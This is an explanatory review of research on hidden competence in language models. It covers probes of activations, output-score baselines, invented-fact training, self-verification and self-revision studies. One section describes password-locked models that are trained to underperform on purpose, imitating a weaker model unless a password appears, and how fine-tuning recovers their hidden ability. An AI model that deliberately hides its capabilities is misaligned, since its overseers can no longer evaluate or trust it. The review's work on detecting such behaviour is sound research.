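A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read something from a model's activations, such as whether a conclusion is valid. If it works on new material, the activations contain information related to the answer. If it fails, that type of probe couldn't find the information in the layers and positions the researchers tested.

Villuri and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from the Qwen3 models and tested them on logical structures left out of training. The table compares the probes with the other measures.

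| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

In its free replies, the 8B model gave neither YES nor NO in 113 of 1,200 cases, which made it look worse at logic than the 4B model. The forced choice removed this problem.

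The probe's success comes only partly from logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.82, so many of the invalid conclusions must have looked implausible on their own. Better evidence that the probe tracks logic comes from conclusions that kept the same words but swapped the roles of two things. On these, the probe scored 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them. This comparison used probes, so it doesn't show how much of the 81% accuracy after the threshold repair reflects plausibility.

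Comparing the margin with the probe separates three reasons why a model's verdicts might be no better than chance:

| Regime | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new threshold or worked examples |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Neither of these |

A model's failure can have more than one cause. Qwen3-0.6B failed the logic test mostly because of miscalibration, but a smaller part of the failure was concealed competence, which shows up as the 0.08 difference between the probe and the margin. In the 8B model, the difference was only 0.008.

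A model can conceal competence because it can represent a judgement separately from its tendency to state it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports evidence of this for maths problems. One probe of the model's activations predicted whether a problem was solvable, another predicted whether the model would call it solvable, and the two relied on different directions.

Villuri and colleagues also built a test on which the model had little hidden competence. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and follows a series of moves, such as three units left and two up, and the model has to judge a statement about where it ends up. The wrong positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so the model couldn't identify a false statement from the position alone. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES to every statement. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe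 0.58, which is almost no signal. On paths of two or three moves, they reached 0.59 and 0.70. The probe therefore doesn't find a strong signal on every task.

But "absent" is too strong a word for the result on long paths. "Undetected", which Villuri and colleagues also use, is safer. Adding up six moves takes only simple arithmetic, and a model that can't do it silently might succeed if it writes down each position. The test shows only that no readable verdict had formed by the time the model had to answer, so it can't distinguish a model that lacks the procedure from one that has it but needs more steps to carry it out.

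### Facts that a model ranks correctly but never produces

For facts, the best-known evidence of hidden competence comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above plausible wrong ones, and measure it for each question:

K = (correct–wrong pairs ranked the right way round) / (all correct–wrong pairs)

K depends on which function scores the answers. An external function uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal one can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function gives a clearly higher average K than every external function.

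Gekhman and colleagues tested versions of Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma-2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess. There are only about 200 capital cities, but billions of possible spouses. Each model produced 1,000 answers per question at a temperature of 1, and the researchers added the correct answer if it was missing. They scored the answers with three external functions (the answer's probability, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True)) and one internal function, a linear probe.

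One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW also makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking by the answer's probability got three pairs right, P(True) got five, and the probe got all eight. But the probe gave its top answer, "Volvo Buses", a score of only 0.465. With the usual threshold of 0.5, it would have rejected every candidate, so a perfect K doesn't guarantee correct verdicts.

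The probe had the highest average K for every combination of model and subject. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external function, which was always P(True). A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 would be a difference of that size. The advantage was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 tries. Luck can explain few of these cases. The published counts for the questions about spouses imply an average of roughly 200 different wrong candidates per question, and with that many, a random ranking would put the correct answer first only about 0.5% of the time.

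This knowledge is hard to use because the model so rarely produces the correct answers. Always taking the most likely token gave an average accuracy of 21.2%. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 sampled answers gave 22.3%, and using the probe to choose gave 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues made sure the correct answer was among the candidates, this last method gave 32.0%.

### Is hidden knowledge already in the output scores?

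Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their results support this for yes-or-no questions about logic, but a misplaced threshold can't explain why the probe in *Inside-Out* ranked answers better than P(True) did. Gekhman and colleagues calculated P(True) from the scores of two tokens, so P(True) puts answers in the same order as the logit margin, and moving the threshold changes the verdicts but not that order.

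There are other reasons to think that the 40% figure overstates what the output scores lack:

- The probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions, whereas P(True) had no examples at all.
- The P(True) prompt asked for "A" or "B" rather than a word such as "correct". Villuri and colleagues found that arbitrary letters could ruin a margin that worked well with ordinary words.
- K counts a tie as a failure. In the Volvo example, P(True) lost one of the eight pairs because it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score of 0.980.

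A probe's advantage can shrink against a stronger baseline. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the wording of questions and answers, token probabilities and agreement between samples into one predictor of errors in answers about cybersecurity. Adding the model's activations raised the predictor's AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. The open-ended questions asked for the catalogue number of a weakness or attack technique, and an answer counted as an error if that number didn't exist. For Qwen2.5 7B, the number alone was enough to detect errors with an AUROC of 0.98, so a probe could do well on this task and still add almost nothing.

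Carmichael (2026) reports in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed 60% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that a probe for correctness beat predictions from the question alone by at most three percentage points. When Villuri and colleagues asked the 4B model to write its own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness better than a probe did (0.95 against 0.82). The model typically erred by writing a fragment, which can be seen without access to its activations.

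Studies that report large advantages for activations often use weaker baselines. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used only 50 labelled questions to find the average difference between activations for correct and incorrect answers, then scored new answers by how far their activations lay in that direction. This beat the answer's log-probability by up to 32 percentage points on science and general knowledge, and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. But the comparison didn't include P(True), which Phalod found much better than the average log-probability for several models on science questions. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that linear models trained on activations often estimated economic statistics better than the model's written answers did. Written answers are an even weaker baseline, since they don't show the underlying scores.

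These studies suggest that output scores contain much of the supposedly hidden information, and nearly all of it on simple logic tests. For obscure facts, some of it is probably available only in the activations, but the amount varies between models, so 40% is not a general figure. A fairer test would give the output scores the same labelled examples as the probe and ask the model for verdicts in ordinary words.

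### What a probe can and can't prove

A probe learns from labels, so it may learn to do the task itself rather than detect an answer the model has already computed. Suppose the activations contain a country's population and total income. A linear probe could learn to combine them into an estimate of income per person, even if the model had never made that estimate. Testing on new examples doesn't rule this out, because the combination would work on those too. Simple probes reduce the risk because they can compute less on their own.

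A probe may also learn to recognise questions the model can answer, rather than correct answers. This can happen if researchers train it on a model's ordinary answers, because the correct ones come mostly from those questions and the wrong ones mostly from others. Such a probe is useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues avoided this by training mainly on questions the model got right. For each question, they paired the model's correct answer with a wrong one sampled at a temperature of 2.

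In that design, the correct answer in each pair was also the one the model was most likely to give, so a probe might learn to detect likely answers instead of correct ones. But such a probe wouldn't rank answers that the model had failed to produce in 1,000 tries above all the others, so this can't fully explain the results.

Probes may also work on one kind of question and fail on another. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) found that truthfulness probes generalised only between tasks that required similar skills. Armstrong and colleagues found that the directions for correctness on science questions, general knowledge and common misconceptions were almost unrelated in two of their models. A probe may therefore fail on a new task because it learned a kind of correctness that doesn't apply there.

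Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *What do your logits know?* (2026) makes the standard distinction between information available in the activations and information that affects the output. To show that a model uses information, researchers have to change the relevant activations and see whether the answer changes. Villuri and colleagues didn't do this, so their threshold repair shows that the margin is informative but not how the model computes it.

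A probe can also miss a capability that the model has, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the capability is missing. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports an experiment that steered a model's output using particular vectors of activations. In five of 72 combinations of model and task, the steering worked even though three decoding methods had failed to read the answer. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a model chose correctly between two actions, but a probe for one of the intermediate steps did worse than a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. Follow-up tests showed that the probe's design had made it insensitive to some of the labels.

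### Recovering a capability that researchers hid

These tests can rarely be checked on ordinary models, because no one knows for certain what those models can do. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem with password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a weaker model. They then tried to recover the strong performance without the password, already knowing how good it should be.

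On the maths task, accuracy stayed low with prompts that used up to ten worked examples, two common tricks for getting round a model's restrictions, or paraphrases of the password. The only prompts that worked were close variations on the password itself.

Light fine-tuning worked much better. On code and maths problems, training on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a full solution.

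Models trained on examples from one academic subject also usually recovered their performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. This is good evidence of hidden competence, since examples about law can't teach a model the answers to biology questions.

Recovery was incomplete in several cases:

- On a task that involved explaining the mistake in a piece of code, models that trained on reference explanations never reached the performance they had with the password. They did reach it with explanations written by the strong version of the same model, so the reference explanations were probably hard for them to imitate.
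- Examples from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised performance above Llama's own level but often left it far below the hidden level, however many examples the researchers used.
- Reinforcement learning, which needed only a way to mark answers, recovered most of the performance on code when the locked model started out reasonably good. It did badly on maths when the locked model imitated one that could hardly solve any problems, because there were too few correct answers to reward.

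Failure to recover a capability can therefore mean that the examples were poor or that the model never found a correct answer to learn from. Success is easier to interpret, but these locks may have been unusually easy to break because the researchers had trained most of the models to perform the task well shortly before or while locking them. Fine-tuning on the weak model's own poor answers even raised accuracy slightly on two of the four tasks. In a separate experiment with tiny models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to recover as those locked afterwards.

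### Does fine-tuning teach or reveal?

If an ordinary model improves after fine-tuning, the training might have taught it the capability, even if there were only a few examples. A single document that gives the winning raffle number could teach a model a fact it had no way of knowing before.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much a model absorbs from its training examples:

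excess description length = (total bits needed to predict the training answers) − n × (bits needed per new answer after training)

The model predicts each answer before it learns from it, and an answer to which it gave probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to encode. Suppose two models train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and both begin by guessing, which takes one bit per answer. One predicts perfectly after ten examples, so it has absorbed about 10 bits. The other improves gradually and averages half a bit per answer over the 1,000 questions, so it has absorbed about 500 bits. Both end up with 100% accuracy, but the first is much more likely to have had the capability already.

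A low figure doesn't prove that the competence was hidden, however. Donoway and colleagues point out that a single example can remove much of the uncertainty about a simple rule, and that some early improvement comes from learning the answer format. The type of training doesn't settle the question either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that good examples can teach a model behaviour it wouldn't have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning may only strengthen what it could already do.

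A more practical check is to compare what the examples contain with what the model can do afterwards. Ten French words with their English translations can show a model what kind of answer to give, but they can't teach it thousands of other words. If it then translates those words correctly, it must have learned them earlier. This reasoning works well for separate facts but is less reliable for procedures, because a few examples may teach the model a general method it had never used.

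Another approach is to look at what the model was trained on. Ye and colleagues note that researchers who test outputs or activations rarely do this.

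## What happens when the material was never in the training data?

Inventing a fact is the surest way to know that it was missing from a model's training data. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that the drug Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari, and taught them to eight open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. This let them compare when a model could first recognise each fact with when it could first produce it.

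### Teaching models invented facts

Each fact appeared in ten differently worded sentences. The models trained only on these sentences, with no questions about the facts. After each pass through the data, the researchers asked the models for the cure (generation) and whether a proposed cure was right (verification). They asked the verification question in two forms, "is the answer correct?" and "is the answer incorrect?", so that always agreeing would not raise a model's score.

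All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. For a while, a model could judge proposed answers well above chance but produce almost no correct answers itself. This gap usually closed with more training, and closed faster in larger models, but Phi-4 Mini (3.8 billion parameters) had a gap throughout. Developers normally use the training loss to follow progress, but it did not show when the gap opened or closed.

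Arithmetic explains some of this head start. If a name like Hoibalbali takes five tokens and a half-trained model gives each one a probability of 60%, it will produce the whole name only about 8% of the time. The same weak association may be enough for the model to favour "True" over "False".

The wrong candidates may also have been easy to reject. Those that Davidson and colleagues give as examples pair an invented drug with a real disease, such as Hoibalbali with malaria. Choosing between Hoibalbali and another invented drug for the same invented disease would be harder, and the models did badly in a later experiment that tested something close to this.

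### Forgetting and updating facts

In that experiment, the researchers rewrote the training sentences so that each fact had a new answer, then continued training. The models switched to producing the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. Nothing in the new sentences indicated that the old answer was wrong, and real updates often omit this too. A news report about a new prime minister rarely adds that the previous one no longer holds the office.

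In another experiment, the models continued training on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. Their ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and then levelled off. Verification ability levelled off higher in larger models and in models that had trained on the invented facts for longer.

A model can therefore recognise a fact that it could never produce or can no longer produce. Self-grading can't reach this hidden competence if the model never writes the name. These experiments tested only the model's verdicts on names that someone else suggested. The paper also defines a measure for models that judge their own answers, but the researchers didn't test best-of-N sampling.

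### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

To see whether the same pattern occurs in commercial models, Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models on three kinds of public record from 2002 to 2024. They couldn't inspect the training data, so they chose subjects that people write about to different degrees: closing values of the S&P 500 share index (a lot), basketball scores (less) and winning lottery numbers (very little). They made the false candidates by shifting index values by up to 2%, shifting scores by up to 10 points, and changing two of the five main lottery numbers.

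The results fit three regimes of training exposure:

| Exposure | Produces the fact | Verifies the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Too little | No | No |
| Intermediate | Unreliably or not at all | Better than it produces it |
| Enough | Yes | Yes |

Older events tended to fall in the first two regimes and recent ones in the third. The change came earliest for share prices and was never complete for lottery numbers. Basketball games from around 2013 are a clear example of the middle regime. GPT 5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time, accepted the correct score 80% of the time, and rejected an altered one 88% of the time. If it judged its own answers equally well, keeping only the ones it accepted would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. That estimate is probably too high, because the model's own wrong scores should be harder for it to reject than randomly altered ones.

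The next table gives averages over the three subjects for models told to use little reasoning.

| Model | Produces the fact | Accepts the true value | Rejects a false value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% |

More reasoning barely changed how many facts the models could produce, as we should expect when the answers are arbitrary. GPT 5.4 still produced 45% of the facts when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to medium. It did become more likely to accept a value whether or not it was true, accepting 90% of true values but rejecting only 61% of false ones. GPT 5.4 Mini's acceptance of true values rose from 71% to 91%, while its rejection of false ones fell from 54% to 43%.

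Some verdicts came from guesses about the test rather than from memory. In one lottery question, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that statements in prompts like this usually match the official record, and accepted the numbers. In another, it reasoned that such specific numbers from two decades ago were probably made up to test it. Guesses like these can lift a model's score above chance even if it never learned the fact.

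The link to training exposure is also indirect. A closing value is one number and a lottery draw is six, so lottery numbers would be harder to produce even if people wrote about them as often as share prices. The invented facts are better evidence that exposure causes the change, and the commercial models show that something similar happens outside the laboratory.

A fourth test used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. The odds that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected a song were roughly 40% lower when it had held the same position in a nearby week than when it was a random song from the top ten. Davidson and colleagues see this as a trace of the multi-verse state. But the song did hold that position in the nearby week, so the models may just be mixing up dates.

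### Why was there no gap on Natural Questions?

Song and colleagues found that filtering a model's answers to Natural Questions raised the score by less than one point, which seems to contradict the gap found in all eight models here. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models had seen those facts often enough to reach the third regime, where they can both produce and verify them.

That can only be part of the answer. Even the largest Qwen-2 model got fewer than half of the questions right, so most of the facts can't have reached the third regime.

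The difference in method explains more. Song and colleagues filtered the model's own answers, which helps only on questions where some of those answers are right and some are wrong. This excludes facts in the first and third regimes, as well as facts in the middle regime that the model recognises but never produces. Suppose 5% of questions have a mixture of right and wrong answers, and filtering raises accuracy on them from 50% to 67%. Overall accuracy then rises by less than one percentage point. Both results can be right, but the smaller one is the better guide to how much self-grading can improve accuracy on facts.

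### Questions inside and outside an open corpus

*LUMOS* tests self-judgement directly. Ye and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions from passages in OLMo 2's public training corpus. For unseen material, they used questions about events after 25 March 2025, by which time the models had already been released. Each model answered every question 11 times. To test self-judgement, they showed a model the question, the options and a proposed answer, and asked it to reply "A" if the answer was correct or "B" if it was not.

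The paper's main result is that the 32-billion-parameter model judges its own answers with 83% accuracy on material it has seen and 49%, about chance, on material it hasn't. The model reasoned before answering when it scored 49%. Without reasoning, it scored 53–55% on unseen questions.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the answers were correct. On the seen academic questions, the 32B model answered 82.97% correctly and made the right judgement 83.76% of the time. A program that always printed "correct" would have made the right judgement 82.97% of the time.

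We can only calculate a range for balanced accuracy, because Ye and colleagues define the four possible outcomes of a judgement but don't publish the counts. The range assumes that the model judged the same answers that count towards its accuracy. On the academic questions, 16.24% of its verdicts were wrong. If all of these were approvals of wrong answers, the model approved 95% of its errors and its balanced accuracy was 52%. If all of them were rejections of correct answers, it caught every error and its balanced accuracy was 90%.

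The table repeats this calculation for each set of questions, using the results without reasoning or examples.

| Questions put to the 32B model | Answers correct | Verdicts correct | Best constant verdict | Possible balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, academic | 83.0% | 83.8% | 83.0% | 52–90% |
| Seen, web | 80.2% | 79.7% | 80.2% | 50–87% |
| Unseen, RealTime QA, filtered | 43.6% | 54.8% | 56.4% | 49–60% |
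| Unseen, current events, filtered | 43.8% | 53.5% | 56.2% | 48–59% |
| Unseen, RealTime QA, unfiltered | 41.8% | 66.9% | 58.2% | 60–72% |
| Unseen, current events, unfiltered | 60.5% | 64.3% | 60.5% | 55–71% |

For their main results, the researchers filtered the unseen questions to exclude facts that might have leaked into training. They made each question open-ended and removed it if any of the three models ever got it right. But this also removed the questions on which a model was most likely to have useful information, and the researchers didn't apply the filter to the seen questions.

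Without the filter, the apparent collapse is much smaller, and by one measure it reverses. The 32B model beat the best constant verdict by 4 to 9 points on unseen questions but at most matched it on seen ones. Its balanced accuracy on the unfiltered unseen questions must have been at least 55%, which is above chance. The model may still judge seen material much better, since its balanced accuracy there could be as high as 90%, but the published figures are not enough to establish this.

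Questions about rare facts fit the same pattern. For subjects that appear often in the corpus, the 32B model answered 92.2% of questions correctly and judged 92.3% of its answers correctly. For subjects that appear exactly once, it answered 68.2% correctly and judged 67.0% correctly. In both cases, marking every answer "correct" would have been about as accurate as the model's judgments.

The 7B model got a higher self-judgement score on unseen material (61–66%) than on seen material (28–34%), probably because it usually said "incorrect", which is right more often when most of the answers are wrong. On the seen academic questions, 72% of its verdicts were wrong but only 24% of its answers were, so it must have rejected at least 63% of its correct answers. A habit of saying "incorrect" fits these numbers better than indiscriminate overconfidence, which is how Ye and colleagues explain its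 results on unseen questions. The prompt may be partly responsible, as Villuri and colleagues found that asking for arbitrary letters could ruin otherwise sound verdicts.

The paper also reports precision (the share of approved answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that the model approves), but these don't help recover the missing counts. For the 7B model on academic questions, both are 14%. If these figures were calculated over all its answers together, the model would have approved more wrong answers than it gave. The researchers may have calculated them for each question and then averaged the results.

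### Rare facts and misleading clues

*LUMOS* reports as its second main result that models store rare facts they fail to express. For subjects that appear once in the corpus, the 7B model chose the right option 54% of the time, while a probe of its activations scored 84%. These numbers aren't comparable, because the probe's score is the average probability it gave to correct answers. A probe that called every answer correct would score 100%.

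Ye and colleagues trained another classifier on the activations, and this one is a fairer comparison because it had to choose among the same four options as the model. It got 76% right, 22 points more than the model. That gap would be strong evidence of hidden competence if the same kind of classifier hadn't also beaten the 7B model by 20 points on the filtered current events, 53% to 33%. Those events took place after the model's release, so its weights can hardly have held the answers. The classifier probably learned clues from how the questions or options were written, and such clues may also explain some of its advantage on rare facts. It had almost no advantage on RealTime QA, so the clues seem to vary between sets of questions.

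*LUMOS* clearly shows that exposure matters much more for facts than for school mathematics. Even without the filter, the 32B model's accuracy was 20 to 41 points lower on unseen factual questions than on seen ones. With reinforcement learning, a model of the same size solved 90% of maths problems from its training set on the first try, and 88% of similar problems it hadn't seen. Those unseen problems called for familiar methods, though, and a skill that was itself missing from the training data is a harder case.

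### Models that never saw a mistake corrected

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this for the skill of correcting errors. They pretrained their own models only on computer-generated maths problems with correct solutions, so the models never saw anyone make a mistake and fix it.

The problems are like school word problems with many linked quantities. In one, the solver might be told that each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks and how several other quantities depend on that number, and then have to find the total in a school. All the numbers wrap around at 23, as hours do at 12 on a clock, to keep the arithmetic easy. The hard part is choosing the order of the steps, and the most common mistake is to start calculating a quantity before the ones it depends on are known.

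The models' activations often showed signs of such a mistake as soon as the models had written the quantity's name. A probe could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate, but that figure covers all the quantities in a problem, most of which the model handled correctly. When the model had made a mistake, the probe detected it only about 60% of the time. In the other 40% or so of cases, the activations wrongly indicated that the quantity was ready, so a check based on them would approve the error. An earlier part of the series, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2024), found that many errors are systematic and that some can be detected before the model writes its first step.

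Ye, Xu and colleagues explain the delay in terms of attention. Before the model writes a name, it has to consider every quantity it might calculate next. Once it has written the name, it can attend to what that one quantity depends on. Judging is easier here because there is less to consider, and the model benefits from this without needing examples of judging.

### Why detecting an error isn't enough

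The researchers then used the probe to correct mistakes. Whenever it flagged a step, a program deleted the step and had the model sample another, up to ten times per solution. On the hardest problems in one test set, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. A perfect detector helped much more, so the gain was small partly because the probe missed some errors and flagged some correct steps. Retrying also works only if the model happens to sample a better step.

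Light fine-tuning didn't solve the problem either. The researchers took a model that had seen only correct solutions and trained it with LoRA, using many different settings, on solutions where each wrong step was immediately followed by a marker to go back and then the right step. The table shows average accuracy over all their tests, with a wrong step inserted 20% of the time.

| Training | Average accuracy |
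|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 91.8% |
| Correct solutions, then corrections with LoRA | 85.2–92.9% |
| Correct solutions, then corrections with all weights trained | 96.9% |
| Corrections from the start | 96.2% |

Training all the weights worked, but it took as much new data as the original pretraining. Ye, Xu and colleagues conclude that a model that learns to solve the problems needs almost no extra training to detect errors, but that correcting them is a separate skill it needs to learn in pretraining.

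The evidence for a separate skill is weaker than it looks, because the better models may have been avoiding mistakes rather than correcting them. The models in the last row went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem, even on long problems. Corrections at that rate could explain the gain, but this doesn't show that they do. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the real mistakes with fake ones by inserting a later step of the solution too early, whether or not it was wrong there. At an insertion rate of 10%, average accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 94.9% for real mistakes. Both kinds of data may only teach a model not to skip ahead.

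The study has very little evidence about prompting. Its own models were trained only to solve maths problems, and the researchers didn't prompt them to check their work. The evidence on prompting is a single example in a footnote, where GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could still label a faulty solution correct even when told that its first line contained a mistake.

### Do ordinary models learn correction from the web?

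Ordinary pretraining data contains corrections, since people argue on forums, mark homework and explain where a program went wrong. Researchers at Essential AI tested whether models learn to correct themselves from such text in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), using 40 partly pretrained versions of OLMo 2. They gave each version a chain of reasoning with a wrong answer, added the word "Wait," and let the model continue.

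The models fixed at least one error in 231 of 240 combinations of model version and task when the errors came from elsewhere, and in 154 of 240 when the errors were their own. Fixing at least one error is a low bar because a second attempt can succeed by luck, and the researchers didn't compare these results with simply answering again.

As pretraining went on, the models more often pointed out errors in their own reasoning. The correlation with the logarithm of training compute was between 0.49 and 0.88, depending on the task. Their success at fixing the errors rose less consistently, with correlations from 0.09 to 0.69. The correlation was lowest for trivia, where knowing that an answer is wrong does little to help find the right one. But every chain of reasoning in the test was wrong, so a model that always objected would have scored perfectly at noticing errors.

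These results also help explain why training after pretraining can work better than Ye, Xu and colleagues would predict. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* reports that training a model to judge its solutions made it much better at detecting and fixing errors in the middle of its reasoning. *SkillFactory* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on their own attempts, rearranged so that failures lead to checks and new tries, and finds that reinforcement learning works better afterwards. Both used models whose pretraining data probably included many corrections, so the training may have strengthened an existing skill that the models trained only on correct solutions didn't have.

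### Withholding a type of problem

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on generated maths problems. The same calculation could appear in a story about animals in a zoo or about teachers in schools, and the researchers varied how often each setting appeared in pretraining.

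In the main experiment, one setting was common and included problems with up to 20 operations, while the other was rare or absent and included only two-operation problems. All the models then went through reinforcement learning on equal numbers of problems from both settings, with rewards based on the known answers.

When the rare setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to extend the models' skill to it. When it made up 1% or more, the models learned to solve even the 20-operation problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue counted a problem as solved if at least one of 128 attempts had both correct steps and a correct answer, so bad luck on a single try doesn't explain the failures.

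The likely reason is that a model with no experience of a setting may produce no correct attempts to reward. Self-grading should do no better in such a case, because the model would have the same failed attempts to choose from and its grades would be less reliable than the answer key used here.

The 1% threshold shouldn't be taken as a general rule. If the percentage refers to tokens, 1% of the 10 billion pretraining tokens is about 100 million, which is a lot of practice at two-step problems. The models were also tiny and trained only on these problems. Web text contains thousands of ways to describe the same sum, so a model trained on it should have much less trouble with a new setting.

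Reinforcement learning could extend a skill that the models partly had. In a separate experiment, models pretrained on problems with up to 10 operations got better at longer ones after practising on problems with 11 to 14, which they could occasionally solve. Practice on problems they could already solve made their first attempts more reliable, but didn't increase the number they could solve when given 128 attempts at each.

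### Facts taught late and skills never taught

None of these experiments combines a missing skill with a full test of self-grading. Davidson and colleagues taught their facts to finished models that already knew what a cure is and how to answer questions about one, so only the names were new. They consider a direct test in pretraining still open, and they studied only facts that a model can recall in one step. The studies that withheld a skill or a type of problem from pretraining used small models and did not ask them to grade their answers.

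Researchers could test this directly by pretraining two otherwise identical models, one of them on a corpus with all material on a particular skill removed. The skill would need clear rules, such as arithmetic in an unusual number system, and the researchers would have to remove explanations and paraphrases as well as worked examples. Both models would then answer problems and judge their own answers, and the researchers would measure balanced accuracy. As a control, they would also give the model trained without the skill the same amount of extra computation without asking it to judge anything. If self-grading helped that model more than the extra computation did, they would need to check whether it had pieced the skill together from related ones. Number systems share most of their rules, so a model that had never seen base 7 might still work it out from base 10.

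## Does asking a model to check and revise its answer help?

Asking a model to check and revise its answer helps on some tasks and lowers accuracy on others. It helps most when the model can test its answer against explicit rules or when the first answer was poor. Many of the reported gains come from poor first answers, which is one reason researchers have disagreed about revision since 2023.

### The dispute of 2023

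Two methods of revising answers became well known in 2023. In Self-Refine, a model criticises its own answer and rewrites it, often several times. In Reflexion, a model writes notes on a failed attempt and uses them in the next one. Both papers reported gains, which many people took as evidence that models could correct themselves.

Later that year, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that can correct an answer doesn't give the right one in the first place. (This is a different team from the one that studied sharpening.) They used school maths problems, common-sense multiple-choice questions, and questions that require combining several facts. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again using the review, for up to two rounds.

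They ran this test in two ways. In one, a program compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the revisions as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer. The table shows accuracy (%) after two rounds.

| Model | Questions | First answer | Revised, with the key | Revised, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
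| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Several facts | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | Maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | Several facts | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

With the key, revision can't lower accuracy, because the model never revises a correct answer. The key also shows when an answer is wrong, which helps a lot on multiple-choice questions. The common-sense questions have five options, so a program that guessed at random among the untried ones would fix half of the errors in two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by revising. GPT-4 would reach 91%, more than it scored by revising.

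Some of the losses without the answer key are small. GPT-4 answered only 200 common-sense questions, so its drop from 82% to 80% is four questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell far too much for chance to explain, but the prompt may be part of the cause, since it told the model to find problems with its answer. Huang and colleagues tried three other wordings on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, including one that said the answer could be either correct or incorrect. None raised either model above its first-answer accuracy, though the best one lowered GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by only half a percentage point.

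Huang and colleagues also found that a weak first prompt explained one of Self-Refine's gains. The task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them, while the feedback identified any missing words. When they reran the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they told the model at the start to use every word, it scored 81.8% on its first attempt and 75.1% after revision.

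### Conditions for a fair test

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field and sets out conditions for a fair test. To show that a model can correct itself, researchers must not use the answer key, and must start from the best first answer the model could give with the same information. To show that revision is better than other methods, they must also compare it with strong alternatives, such as taking the most common of several answers.

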